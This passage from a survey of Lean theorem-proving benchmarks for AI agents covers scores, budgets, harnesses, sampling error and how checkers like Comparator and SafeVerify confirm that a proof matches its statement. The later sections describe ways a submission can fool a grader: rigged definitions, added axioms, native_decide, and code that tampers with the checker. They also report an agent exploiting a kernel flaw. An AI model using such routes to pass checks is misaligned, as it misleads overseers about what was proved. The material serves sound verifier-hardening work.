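*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from textbook exercises, but it gives the agent a finished statement with the missing context already filled in. The exercises come from optimisation, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis, and they often refer to an algorithm or assumption elsewhere in the chapter. Software looks up each reference, then the references inside it, down to a fixed depth. A language model then uses the results to rewrite the exercise so that it can stand alone.

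In the first review, the reviewing model accepted 26.5% of the exercises unchanged, and repairs raised the usable share to 54.3%. After translation into Lean, a further review rejected 7.5% of the candidate declarations because they did not match the informal version. The published benchmark has 1,000 proof targets from 778 exercises, and an exercise counts as solved only if the agent proves all its targets.

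GPT-5.4 solved 11.7% of the exercises with 32 attempts and no tools, and 44% in an agent loop with feedback from Lean. On a sample of 200 exercises with an eight-hour limit, two specialised agents, M2F and Aristotle, solved 71.5% and 62.5% respectively. Long and colleagues examined M2F's 57 failures and found that 31 involved missing library results or difficulty using the library, 39 involved trouble dividing up and managing a long proof, and many involved both.

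The 341 results in AutoformBench come from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes from MIT. Cabannes and colleagues deliberately picked ones whose proofs go beyond what Mathlib covers directly. Experts wrote the formal statements with any definitions those statements need. The agent has to supply the proofs and whatever else they require. About two thirds of the tasks have a single `sorry`, and the largest has 59. These are the main results, published in November 2026, with at most $200 of model use per task:

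| Model | Solved, of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 (62%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 (59%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 (53%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 (53%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 (52%) |
| Kimi K3 | 165 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 (44%) |

Successful solutions consisted mostly of supporting theory. Of the 281 solutions by GPT-6 Astra, 93% used new lemmas and 73% introduced new definitions. Counting only code that the final proof depends on, the median solution had 300 lines, and 94% of all such code was outside the proofs of the target statements. Agents rarely succeeded without testing their code as they went. On the tasks with a single `sorry`, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 in the agent loop, but only 6 when it had to answer in one go.

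Cabannes and colleagues conclude that missing theory matters more than field, but the evidence is indirect. Largely the same tasks were easy for all nine models. Every model solved a shared set of 129 tasks, no model solved another 59, and a stronger model usually solved nearly everything that a weaker one did. Fewer models solved the tasks for which GPT-6 Astra's solution was longer (correlation −0.84). This fits the conclusion, but a solution can be long because it builds missing theory or because the mathematical argument is long, and the correlation does not separate the two. Field also made some difference, since GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 tasks on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves. RLMEval gives more direct evidence because its two modes test the same model on the same theorems with and without the auxiliary lemmas.

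Gaps in Mathlib limit these benchmarks as they do FormalQualBench. Yuan and colleagues left 23 of their problems without Lean statements for this reason.

### An agent that adds 2,000 lines of its own

Bézout's theorem is one of the tasks in AutoformBench. In its classical form, two curves of degrees m and n in the projective plane over an algebraically closed field meet in exactly mn points, counted with multiplicity, if they have no common component. Opus 5 attempted the task in two harnesses. In the benchmark's standard loop, it added 442 lines and stopped with a central part of the argument unfinished. In Claude Code, it added 1,740 lines and completed the proof. GPT-6 Astra's longest accepted solution to any task added 2,763 lines, and one of the model's solutions depended on 77 new definitions.

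Even when the agent builds a lot of new theory, nobody has to read its code to check that it proved the given statement. The grading software copies the agent's files into a fresh workspace, where the benchmark's own files hold the statement and all the definitions it uses. The agent's definitions occur only in the proof, and the kernel can unfold them like abbreviations until only notions from Mathlib and the benchmark remain. A wrong definition can therefore waste the agent's time, but it cannot make a false theorem provable. For example, if the agent defines its own version of multiplicity incorrectly, it may prove many lemmas about the wrong notion, but to finish it has to connect them to the statement, and the kernel will reject any connection that does not hold.

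But if the agent also writes the definition of multiplicity in the statement, it could assign multiplicity mn to one of the points where the curves meet and 0 to all the others. The total would be mn by definition, and the agent would have to prove little more than that the curves meet. The kernel would accept the proof, and the statement would still look like Bézout's theorem to anyone who did not read the definition.

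A person has to check the agent's definitions only if the statement uses them, directly or through other definitions, so the number of lines in a solution is a poor guide to how much there is to check. For the median task that GPT-6 Astra solved, the benchmark's own definitions behind the statement take up 22 lines, while the solution has about 300. To find out what the agent proved, a person can read the statement and those 22 lines, along with Mathlib's definitions where needed, and skip the rest.

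The rest of the code does matter if other people want to build on it. A definition used only as a step in one proof may appear in the statement of the next theorem, and then it has to be correct. It also has to be general enough to reuse and easy enough to maintain. Cabannes and colleagues note that the kernel can accept an agent's code that is not good enough for a library such as Mathlib.

### Who checks fidelity, and how often

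When agents prove given statements, the benchmark's builder has to ensure only once that the formal statements match the intended theorems. For AutoformBench, one expert formalised each result, a second expert reviewed it, and the researchers then checked it again with help from AI models. This work includes catching mistakes in the sources. One book on submodular functions, which assign numbers to the subsets of a set V, gives the smallest value of such a function F as F(V) minus the smallest ℓ₁ norm in a certain set of vectors, but both terms should be halved. For example, suppose V has one element, F of the empty set is 0 and F(V) is −3. The smallest value is then −3, but the printed formula gives −3 − 3 = −6. The Lean statement uses the corrected formula.

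After this review, software could grade all 3,069 runs by the nine models without anyone rereading a statement, and a tenth model would need no further review. If the author gets a statement wrong, the error affects every model's score, as the 28 faulty statements in PutnamBench did, but one correction fixes it for everyone.

In statement translation, every answer is a new statement that a person or model must compare with the original. Chen and colleagues tested four methods with two models each on 143 theorems, producing 1,144 submissions, and each one that compiled needed its own review. Using models as reviewers reduces the work for people, but the number of reviews still grows with the number of answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) describes a pipeline for turning 398 research problems into Lean statements. Two models compared each candidate with a translation back into English, made without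 access to the original problem, and checked whether the statement was vacuous or trivial. Both models had to approve a candidate on both checks, and only 221 candidates passed.

When an agent builds missing theory, whoever checks the theorem must also read the new definitions, and each new paper or textbook brings more of them. One Lean development in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) has 136 files and about 26,000 lines for one research paper. To keep the checking manageable, the software lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the paper's assumption that it formalises, links to its definition, and marks anything the paper leaves implicit. The paper's author can then confirm the theorem assumption by assumption without reading the Lean proofs. Each new paper needs its own full check by its author.

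## What a score says about a proof agent

A single model's score varies widely between benchmarks, so no one score is the percentage of graduate-level theorems an agent can prove. Claude Opus 5 proved 99% of the theorems in Vals AI's ProofBench, 62% of the tasks in AutoformBench and 29% of the theorems in FormalTCS. The three tests differed in their problems, budgets, tools and number of attempts.

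*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that a leaderboard row for any AI agent describes a model together with its harness, tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget, and also depends on who judges success. On one benchmark outside mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labeled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model did. Lean benchmarks largely avoid this problem because the kernel checks the proofs, but their scores still depend on the rest of the agent's setup.

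### FormalProofBench, from 33.5% to full marks

*FormalProofBench* appeared in March 2026 with 200 private problems from qualifying exams and advanced textbooks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it with outside Lean experts. The benchmark's public leaderboard is called ProofBench. Six experienced Lean users chose and formalised the problems. Each problem had to go beyond olympiad-style mathematics and challenge a reasonably capable model of late 2025. Mathlib also had to contain enough to state and prove it.

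The set leans towards analysis, with 56 problems in real analysis, 34 in probability and stochastic analysis, and 26 in functional analysis. Number theory has 23, logic and model theory 21, algebra 18, algebraic geometry 15, and linear algebra 7. Because a score averages over this mix, an agent that is good at analysis and poor at algebraic geometry scores higher than it would on a more even set.

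One published example asks for a bounded continuous function f on the positive real numbers that tends to 0 at infinity and for which |f|ᵖ has an infinite integral for every p > 0. The function f(x) = 1/log(x + 2) works. Every power of log(x + 2) is eventually smaller than x, so |f|ᵖ is eventually larger than 1/x, whose integral to infinity is infinite. The accepted Lean proof is 66 lines long, although a student could write this argument in a few lines.

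The harness allows a model 40 turns per problem. The model can search Mathlib with Loogle, a search engine for theorems and definitions, and it can run Lean code and read the errors. It can submit one proof, and it scores nothing if it never submits. Some proofs depend on theorems that had only recently entered Mathlib, which the benchmark's builders included to test whether models look things up. These are some of the March results:

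| Model | Solved, of 200 | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 (33.5%) | $1.34 | 67 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 (18.5%) | $1.26 | 166 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 (18%) | $0.84 | 186 min |
| GPT-5 | 34 (17%) | $0.89 | 84 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 (13.5%) | $1.10 | 24 min |
| GPT-5 Nano | 25 (12.5%) | $0.05 | 67 min |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 16 (8%) | $0.12 | 62 min |
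| GPT-5 Mini | 14 (7%) | $0.21 | 47 min |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 6 (3%) | $0.13 | 63 min |

GPT-5 Nano beat the larger GPT-5 Mini, and DeepSeek V3.2 did better with its reasoning switched off. These results would be odd if the score measured only mathematical ability. How a model uses its turns probably explains some of them. Models often failed by repeatedly searching for a lemma that does not exist, while the stronger models ran code early and searched only to fill gaps. Models that ran more code tended to score higher, but the correlation across the 13 models was modest, and GPT-5 did fairly well although it rarely ran code.

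By 29 October 2026 four systems had full marks on the leaderboard, which uses a private set of 100 problems. These are some of its 54 entries:

| System | Solved, of 100 | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| AlephProver | 100 | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
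| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | $1.71 | 5 min 8 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99 | $0.78 | 6 min 20 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | $1.79 | 9 min 51 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 | $0.47 | 8 min 16 s |
| Aristotle | 86 | not recorded | not recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | $1.44 | 8 min 40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26 | $0.78 | 14 min 49 s |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16 | $0.14 | 7 min 3 s |

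The best scores in March (33.5%) and October (100%) are not directly comparable, because the March figure covers 200 problems and the October figures cover 100. Vals AI also warns against comparing scores on the current version, 1.1, with earlier ones, and no model appears in both tables. But the October table alone shows a large improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February, solved 26 of the same 100 problems. The cost figures are averages over all problems, including those a model failed to prove, so Gemini's 78 cents a problem works out at $3 for each theorem it proved, compared with 56 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

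Vals AI changed its grader to accept proofs that use `native_decide`. This Lean tactic proves a goal by compiling and running a program, so the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The earlier grader rejected such proofs, but the instructions had only prohibited new axioms, and Vals AI decided that it had been enforcing a rule it had never stated. The change altered seven models' scores by one problem each, which is also the gap between the four systems that scored 100 and the four that scored 99. FormalQualBench would reject these proofs because it allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

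The lowest scores on the board are a poor measure of mathematical ability. Nearly all of DeepSeek V4's submissions succeeded, but it almost never submitted. It usually ran out of turns instead, even though the harness displays a turn counter, gives increasingly urgent warnings over the last ten turns, and offers only the submission tool on the final turn. The March finding about running code has not held up well. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 made far fewer tool calls than most models on the board, and the balance between searching and running code no longer predicts the score.

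### Tools, attempts and budget

Two systems on the leaderboard, Aristotle and AlephProver, are specialised provers that run in their own harnesses. They can return a whole file with separate helper lemmas, while the general models have to fit everything into a single proof. Aristotle also used a later release of Lean and Mathlib, and it searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems because Vals AI had no way to turn off web search. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, stores Aristotle's score but doesn't show it on its chart.

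It is hard to know how much web search helped Aristotle. It solved all 40 problems on which it did not search and failed on 14 of the 60 on which it did. It probably searched when a problem was hard, so comparing the two groups cannot show what it would have scored offline.

The results for AlephProver, made by Logical Intelligence, show the effect of budget more clearly. Vals AI first ran it with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, and it solved 99 of 100 problems. Logical Intelligence then explained that it had meant to allow more, so Vals AI reran the same problems with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and AlephProver solved all 100. The problem it had missed was an exercise from Robin Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry, about how the dimension drops when a hypersurface cuts a variety. Solving it took 69 minutes and cost $113, so the original spending limit, not the time limit,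 had been the obstacle. AlephProver had also failed this problem in three additional attempts under the old limits, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the later success.

AlephProver scored 100 on a second try with more money, while every other entrant on the board had only one run. Its score is still a fair measure of whether the system can prove these theorems at all, but someone choosing a system to use every day would learn more from a score at a fixed cost. Scores on FormalQualBench similarly depend on its time limit.

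The harness, the software around the model, can matter as much as the budget. Lwin ran Claude Fable 5 at low reasoning effort on 100 tasks from PutnamBench. The model solved 96 tasks for $157 on its own and 100 for $350 with Lwin's harness. With another harness, Numina-Lean-Agent, it solved 86 for $2,011, so a harness can make a model both worse and much more expensive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, Lwin's harness increased the number of tasks solved within the benchmark's rules from 93 to 100 and reduced the total cost from $69 to $62.

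Scores are far lower without a harness. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, 100 from undergraduate textbooks and 100 from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote the formal statements, and three more experts checked each one by translating it back into ordinary mathematics. The models had to write complete proofs without running Lean or searching Mathlib. The best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones with eight attempts at each.

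These figures use a measure called Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate for that problem is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. A model that succeeds once in 32 attempts gets a Pass@8 of 8/32, so the problem adds a quarter of a point to its total.

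GPT-5.5 scored 6.5% on the undergraduate theorems with one attempt and 16% with eight, so either number could be reported from the same runs. If every theorem had had the same 6.5% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would have solved about 42%. The actual figure is much lower because the successes were concentrated on a few theorems, and more attempts rarely solved the others.

Pu and colleagues found that most failed proofs on MA-ProofBench cited Mathlib theorems that do not exist, used the wrong names for ones that do, or left part of the argument unfinished. The models often knew the mathematics. GPT-5.5 graded GLM-5.1's informal proofs as correct for 90 of the undergraduate theorems and 75 of the doctoral ones, but with 32 attempts at each theorem in Lean, GLM-5.1 proved only one undergraduate theorem and no doctoral ones. An agent that can run Lean finds out immediately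 when a name is wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do in a harness that lets them run Lean.

### lean-eval and its growing problem set

Anyone can propose a problem for lean-eval, the Lean developers' benchmark, and the maintainers review proposals in public. Anyone can also submit a solution. Under the Lean project's instructions, a problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the submission.

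In June 2026 the catalogue, published as Lean's *Problems*, had 112 main problems. They ranged from fairly routine results, such as symplectic matrices having determinant 1, to some of the best-known theorems in mathematics, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture. Many entries include a reference and a sketch of an informal proof. Around that time, ByteDance's Seed Prover led lean-eval with 45 problems solved.

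By September, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems on lean-eval's leaderboard, and the set had apparently grown to 304 main problems. The leading share would then be 40% in June and 87% in September, but the two percentages refer to different sets. The June set had only 112 problems, so at least 152 of Axiom Prover's solutions are to problems added later. Many of the added problems come from recent research papers. The organisers mostly avoid open problems, but Axiom Prover's solutions also include a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, whose existence was an open question for decades.

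lean-eval's organiser had hoped that the problems would be mostly out of reach for public models at launch, and used Aristotle to help select them. If a single query to Aristotle could solve a problem, the organiser usually dropped it as too easy. The organiser openly describes this as a handicap for Aristotle on the leaderboard.

The handicap can be large. Suppose there are 100 candidate problems, and Aristotle and an equally strong rival can each solve 60 of them with one query, including 40 that both can solve. After the organiser drops the 60 that Aristotle can solve, the rival can still solve 20 of the remaining 40, while Aristotle solves none on its first query. The rival's score falls from 60% to 50%, and Aristotle's falls from 60% to zero. The filter makes the set harder for both systems, but it lowers the score most for the system used to filter. FormalProofBench also describes a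 search for problems that would challenge models of the time, but not a filter based on one particular system.

The entries on the leaderboard are also self-selected. According to the README for the results (Lean, 2026), the log records only successes. Each record contains the date, the exact version of the submission and a model name that the submitter types in, but no field for cost, running time or number of attempts. A team that solved 45 problems may have tried 46 or all of them. A success stays in the log even if a later submission from the same user fails.

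Submitters can describe how they got a proof, but they don't have to. Seed Prover's entries generally have a note that the system found the proof automatically. Several of Axiom Prover's entries have only the note "Change the name for model". Comparator checks the proof but cannot detect how much a person contributed to it, so readers have to trust the submitter's claim that an agent worked alone.

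The resources available to solvers also change. FormalQualBench fixes one release of Lean and Mathlib, but lean-eval follows new releases. Its current rules also let solutions import other libraries, including one on the classification of finite simple groups and one based on the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. A theorem that required a lot of new code in June may require much less now. The list of solved problems is good evidence that each of those theorems has a Lean proof, but weaker evidence for ranking the systems.

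### Public proofs and training data

A solution also shows less about an agent's ability if the agent was trained on the proof. Vals AI keeps its test problems private for this reason, but that mainly keeps the Lean versions out of training data. The problems come from standard textbooks and exams, so models have probably been trained on informal proofs of many of them. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can write known mathematics in Lean than that it can find new arguments.

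Running a test can also leak its problems. AlephProver runs on Logical Intelligence's servers, which had received all 100 private problems before the second run. The three repeat failures under the old budget suggest that the larger budget made the difference here, rather than prior exposure. But each evaluation of an outside service sends the problems to another company.

An agent may find the answer to a public benchmark problem online. According to the notes to lean-eval's problem on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a Lean proof exists outside Mathlib, and there are proofs in three other proof assistants. Seed Prover has solved this problem. It may not have used any of those proofs, but its success is weaker evidence of independent proving than success on a theorem that nobody had formalised.

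Manrique and colleagues report that an agent did reuse public work on SqueezeBench, their benchmark in which agents try to improve mathematical bounds and Lean checks each improvement. The agent searched the web, found a public Lean formalisation of a published construction and adapted it. The rules allow this if the licence permits it and the agent credits the source. For someone who wants a checked result, an adapted proof is as good as a new one. Reuse is a problem only when the score is meant to predict how the agent will do on a theorem without a public proof.

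Benchmark builders can reduce the risk that proofs leak into training data, but they can't eliminate it. The public repository of *LiveLeanTriathlon*, the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, leaves out the informal and formal proofs for this reason. On lean-eval, submitters can keep an accepted proof private or agree to its publication two months later. Publishing proofs lets other people inspect and reuse them, but also makes them available to later models, which may then get the same credit for an easier task.

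### Sampling error

Even with a private set and a fixed budget, a score depends on which problems happened to be in the set. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 67 of 200 problems in March, a share of p = 0.335. If the problems were a random sample from a large collection, the standard error would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.335 × 0.665 / 200) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the model's success rate on the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 40%. With only 23 problems the uncertainty is much greater. A score of 14 on FormalQualBench is 61%, with an interval from roughly 41% to 78%.

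The formula fails for a perfect score, because it gives an error of zero. A system that proves 97% of similar problems would still solve 100 in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A score of 100 out of 100 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

When two agents attempt the same problems, only the problems that one solves and the other doesn't can distinguish them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol differ on only one problem in ProofBench. Vals AI ran each agent only once, and one rerun could remove that difference.

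These intervals are also too narrow as statements about "graduate-level theorems", because experts choose the benchmark problems rather than drawing them at random from graduate mathematics. They often choose several from the same book, and only ones that Mathlib can express. A larger set would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. The calculation makes even less sense for lean-eval, since the problem set keeps changing and the log does not record failures.

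### Proof quality

None of these scores measures how readable or reusable a proof is, and the lean-eval organisers state explicitly that they are not trying to measure this. But Mathlib's reviewers look for general lemmas, clear structure and pieces that other proofs can use.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise these qualities. It used 218 pairs of proofs from proposed changes to Mathlib, each with a first version and the revised version that Mathlib accepted. In one pair, the first version re-proved a result that Mathlib already had, and the revision replaced that part with a single line. The models could search the library as it stood at the time, and they scored each version without knowing that the other existed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of pairs. The weakest of the six models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did so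 in 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

The pairs show that correct proofs differ in quality in ways that a model can partly detect. Caldwell did not grade any of the agents' benchmark proofs, so these results don't measure their quality. The scores are also too noisy for a leaderboard. When Caldwell reran the judge on the same proofs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed.

A harness can even reward proofs that are hard for a library to reuse. The general models on ProofBench have to submit a single proof, so they cannot state helper lemmas separately. One accepted 141-line proof shows when a Noetherian scheme, a basic object in algebraic geometry, is integral. Inside it, the model proves that if a point lies on two different irreducible components of the scheme, then the ring of functions near that point is not an integral domain. Other proofs could use this fact, but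 only after someone extracts it and states it as a named lemma.

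## Whether a submission proves the formal statement it was given

A benchmark score counts accepted submissions, so it depends on the test for acceptance. The simplest test is to compile the agent's file and look for errors and `sorry` warnings, but a file can pass this test without proving the theorem that the benchmark set. In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, compared the simple test with a stricter tool, SafeVerify, on proofs by general coding agents:

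| Agent and model | Compiled without `sorry` | Also passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

About a tenth of the files that compiled failed the stricter test. Most of the failures came from `native_decide`, which proves a goal by running a compiled program. In one proof it only calculated that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another it was the entire proof. That problem, from the Putnam Competition, asks how many pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} meet a certain condition, and the agent had the program check every pair. Sonnet also occasionally added axioms, which its instructions prohibited.

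### Why a clean compile is weak evidence

Lean runs parts of a file while compiling it. Tactics and macros are programs, and a submission can include its own. These can do anything other programs can, such as change files on the machine, and they can also change how Lean reads the rest of the file. A submission can therefore influence the process that reports whether it has errors.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. This is a precaution and doesn't imply that agents usually cheat. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he hasn't seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. But an agent's solution can run to thousands of lines, and nobody wants to read them all to check for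 exploits.

The table lists the main ways in which a file can compile and still fail to prove the given statement.

| What goes wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Part of the proof is missing, perhaps in a distant lemma | Listing the axioms, where a missing proof appears as `sorryAx` |
| An extra assumption enters | Comparing the axioms with a list of permitted ones |
| A theorem skips the kernel check | Running the kernel again on the compiled result |
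| The statement keeps its wording but its meaning shifts | Comparing the statement, with all its definitions, with a trusted copy |
| The theorem is absent from the compiled result | Looking it up there by name |
| The submission interferes with the checker or the trusted files | Compiling the submission in isolation and checking the result from outside |

Searching the text for forbidden words is a poor substitute for these checks, because the text doesn't always show what Lean produces from it. FormalQualBench reports a case in which a coding agent introduced an assumption that a text scan missed and Comparator caught.

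### How Comparator checks a submission

Comparator carries out all the checks in the table. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, built it with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's README on Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file, a solution file and a short configuration file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. For the theorem `small_sum` from the first section, the challenge file would hold the statement 1 + 1 = 2 followed by `sorry`, and the solution file would hold the same statement followed by its proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

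1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. Code in the sandbox can read the disk, but it can write to almost nothing except the project's build directory.
2. It exports the compiled challenge to a simple data format, again in a sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration on which the theorem's statement depends is the same in both exports.
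5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

The submitted code runs only in the third step. The later steps work on exported data, which cannot run anything.

The export is needed because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the addresses in them without checking, which is fast but unsafe if someone has tampered with a file. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), the tool's developer, Henrik Böving, explained that a damaged file could at worst take over the exporter, which runs as a separate process and can only pass data to Comparator. If the two shared a process, the file might be able to make Comparator report that it had accepted a proof when it had not.

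In the comparison step, Comparator checks that the two files agree on the statement and on everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The statement of `small_sum` depends on the natural numbers, addition and equality. If the solution file gave the plus sign another meaning, both files would still contain the text 1 + 1 = 2, but the elaborated statements would refer to different operations and Comparator would reject the solution. For the Banach–Mazur theorem, the dependencies include norms, continuous functions and the real numbers. The comparison also covers the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially. Definitions that occur only in the proof don't have to match anything in the challenge file.

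Apart from the isolation, the tool is small. In October 2025 Böving counted 176 lines of code for the comparison, the axiom check and the kernel run. Most of the running time goes into compiling and exporting.

### Trusted and untrusted files in lean-eval

The Lean developers' own benchmark, lean-eval, uses three files for each problem, according to a security document that leanprover, the developers' GitHub organisation, published in May 2026. `Challenge.lean` holds the formal statement, which the problem's author writes and reviewers approve. `Submission.lean` holds the solver's proof. The benchmark's software generates `Solution.lean`, which repeats the statement from `Challenge.lean` and proves it in one step by citing the solver's theorem.

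Solvers therefore don't write the file that Comparator treats as the solution. They can restructure their own code and add files, as long as the one-line proof in `Solution.lean` still works with their final theorem. The grading service takes `Challenge.lean`, `Solution.lean` and the configuration from a clean copy on every run, so a solver's changes to those files have no effect.

Lean's current instructions don't allow problem statements to import the outside libraries that solutions can use. This limits how much code must be correct for a statement to mean what its author intended.

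The security document also covers the sandbox, which could fail without anyone noticing. Before each evaluation, the service runs a test submission that tries to write to five places, and confirms that it succeeds only in the one the rules allow. In May, lean-eval ran only Lean's official kernel. It now also requires a second kernel, Nanoda, to accept the proof.

### What a pass guarantees

If Comparator accepts a solution, three things hold:

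- The theorem has exactly the statement in the challenge file, including every definition behind it.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones.
- Every kernel in the configuration has accepted the proof.

The guarantee that a submission proves the given statement holds only if the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy. Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the challenge file, because it only checks that the solution matches that file. To save time, users may download a compiled copy of Mathlib if they trust it to contain the definitions they expect.

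The user must also not have already compiled the solution, or any other untrusted file, in the environment where the check runs. Compiling such a file could have run code that altered the challenge file, and Comparator would then compare the solution with the wrong statement.

This condition worried some of the tool's intended users. Rute (2025) asked about people's experience with it in *Does anyone use Comparator?*. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI on Erdős problems, replied that he often works on a solution for a long time and has nearly always compiled it already. Rute answered that solvers can compile as much as they like if the challenge file is stored somewhere safe, such as a public repository, and the final check runs on a fresh machine. Proof agents compile constantly, so a benchmark has to separate the agent's workspace from the grading machine, as AutoformBench does by copying solutions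 into a fresh workspace.

Rute also thought that people who ignored the condition would still get the best check available for Lean, since the attacks the condition prevents were beyond the AI of the time and almost all Lean users. That view was reasonable in December 2025 but is now out of date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent turned a single flaw in Lean's kernel into two different exploits. This doesn't mean that agents will do so while proving theorems, but a fresh machine costs very little.

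The strength of the guarantee about axioms depends on which axioms are permitted. Vals AI permits native evaluation on ProofBench, which means trusting Lean's compiler as well. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each such computation, so the axiom list shows how many results a proof takes from compiled programs. Comparator cannot recheck those results because it has no access to the compiler.

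The guarantee about the kernel assumes that Lean's logic is consistent and that at least one of the kernels used has no bug that the proof exploits. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists kernel bugs that could have let a false theorem past Comparator when it ran the official kernel alone. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual now tells users to turn on an option that adds several independently written kernels.

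All three guarantees depend on Comparator's code and on the sandbox, which relies on the operating system and hardware. The user must also run the check from an account without administrator rights. These are ordinary assumptions about computer security, not about the mathematics.

### Why the comparison is literal

Comparator compares the two elaborated statements symbol by symbol, without computing anything. According to James Hanson, in the discussion that Olšák (2026) started with *Checking disproofs with comparator*, the exact rule is that the two theorems must have the same name, type and universe levels. Universe levels are indices that Lean attaches to types so that no type can contain itself.

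Comparator could instead have used definitional equality, the kernel's test of whether two expressions compute to the same thing. By that test, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are the same statement. In the October discussion, Joseph Myers noted that the choice makes little mathematical difference. He said definitional equality would accept two statements as the same if they differ only because Lean reached the same structure through different imports, but literal comparison is better when a problem requires an answer in a particular form, such as a numeral, rather than any expression that computes to it. Literal comparison is also easier to program correctly and to explain.

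However, Comparator can reject correct proofs over trivial differences. In the thread Patel opened, Eric Wieser pointed out that even identical text can produce different terms in two files. This happens because Lean creates auxiliary declarations as it processes a file and reuses them later, and their names depend on what came earlier in the file.

A more lenient test, which checks whether the proved statement is definitionally equal to the original, can also reject correct proofs, though less often. Thomas Zhu, of the Seed-Prover team, reported in January 2026 that the team had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. They looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and for their final results they also tested for definitional equality. That test rejected a few correct proofs because a standard line at the top of the file had changed how Lean elaborated the statement. People inspected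 those cases and found no tricks.

In lean-eval, the generated file `Solution.lean` avoids some of these rejections. The literal comparison applies to this file, which repeats the challenge's statement. When the file cites the solver's theorem, Lean only requires the two statements to be definitionally equal. A solver who has proved 2 = 2 can therefore get credit for 1 + 1 = 2, and Comparator still reports on the exact statement the author wrote.

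In a May 2025 discussion with Tsoukalas and others, Rute argued that a secure checker may reject a few correct proofs but must never accept a wrong one. This rule is sensible for benchmarks because an agent's developer has good reason to report a wrongly rejected proof, which someone can then examine, while a wrongly accepted proof is likely to go unnoticed. But where the leading systems are one problem apart, as on ProofBench, a single false rejection can change the ranking.

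Literal comparison also leaves no way to submit a disproof. Olšák raised the case of a challenge whose statement is false, where the right response is to prove its negation. The two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is an example. An agent that finds the counterexample has shown that the statement is false, which the benchmark's author needs to know, but Comparator rejects it just as it rejects an agent that found nothing.

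Böving suggested writing a second challenge with "not" in front of the statement. This works for most theorems, but not for those that claim something about types at every universe level. The negation of such a theorem should only require a counterexample at one level, and Lean cannot state that directly. Olšák proposed letting users add their own comparison rules, and Böving refused. He argued that if the rules could vary, people would no longer know what passing Comparator meant, and that a badly chosen rule would damage confidence in Lean. The only exception is for definition holes, where the author leaves a definition for the solver to supply and a person or another program has to judge the answer.

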